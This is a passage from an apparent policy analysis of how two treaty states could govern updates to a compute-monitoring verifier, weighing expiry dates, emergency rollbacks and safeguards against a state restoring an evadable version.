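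If version 2 expires after a year, the two states have to review it, and neither can keep an outdated model in place by doing nothing. But as under the lapse rule, the verifier would stop running if they did not agree on a renewal. As the deadline approached, the state that cares less about the verifier could demand concessions for renewing it, and an unrelated crisis at that time would leave both without a verifier. It would be better for expiry to trigger extra visits while the verifier keeps running, until the commission approves a renewal or a replacement.

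Emergency rollback is necessary because some faults must be dealt with before both states can approve a fix. If version 2 suddenly flags thousands of lawful jobs in B, for example, B must be able to stop the resulting inspections within hours. But B could also use a rollback to restore a version it knows how to evade, perhaps just before starting a hidden run. A and B could limit this abuse by allowing each state one unilateral rollback per version, requiring it to hand over the records that prompted the decision, and starting the visits to new-chip halls on the day of the rollback. They could also keep version 2 running in the background and seal its results for inspectors to examine once the commission has settled the dispute.

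Of the four measures, the technical group and the pre-approved classes would help most with ordinary updates, and A and B could try both on minor corrections before relying on them for anything important. They would need rollback as a precaution from the first day. Expiry is worth adding only if the treaty already has a safe default, because otherwise it puts the whole verifier at risk to speed up one decision.
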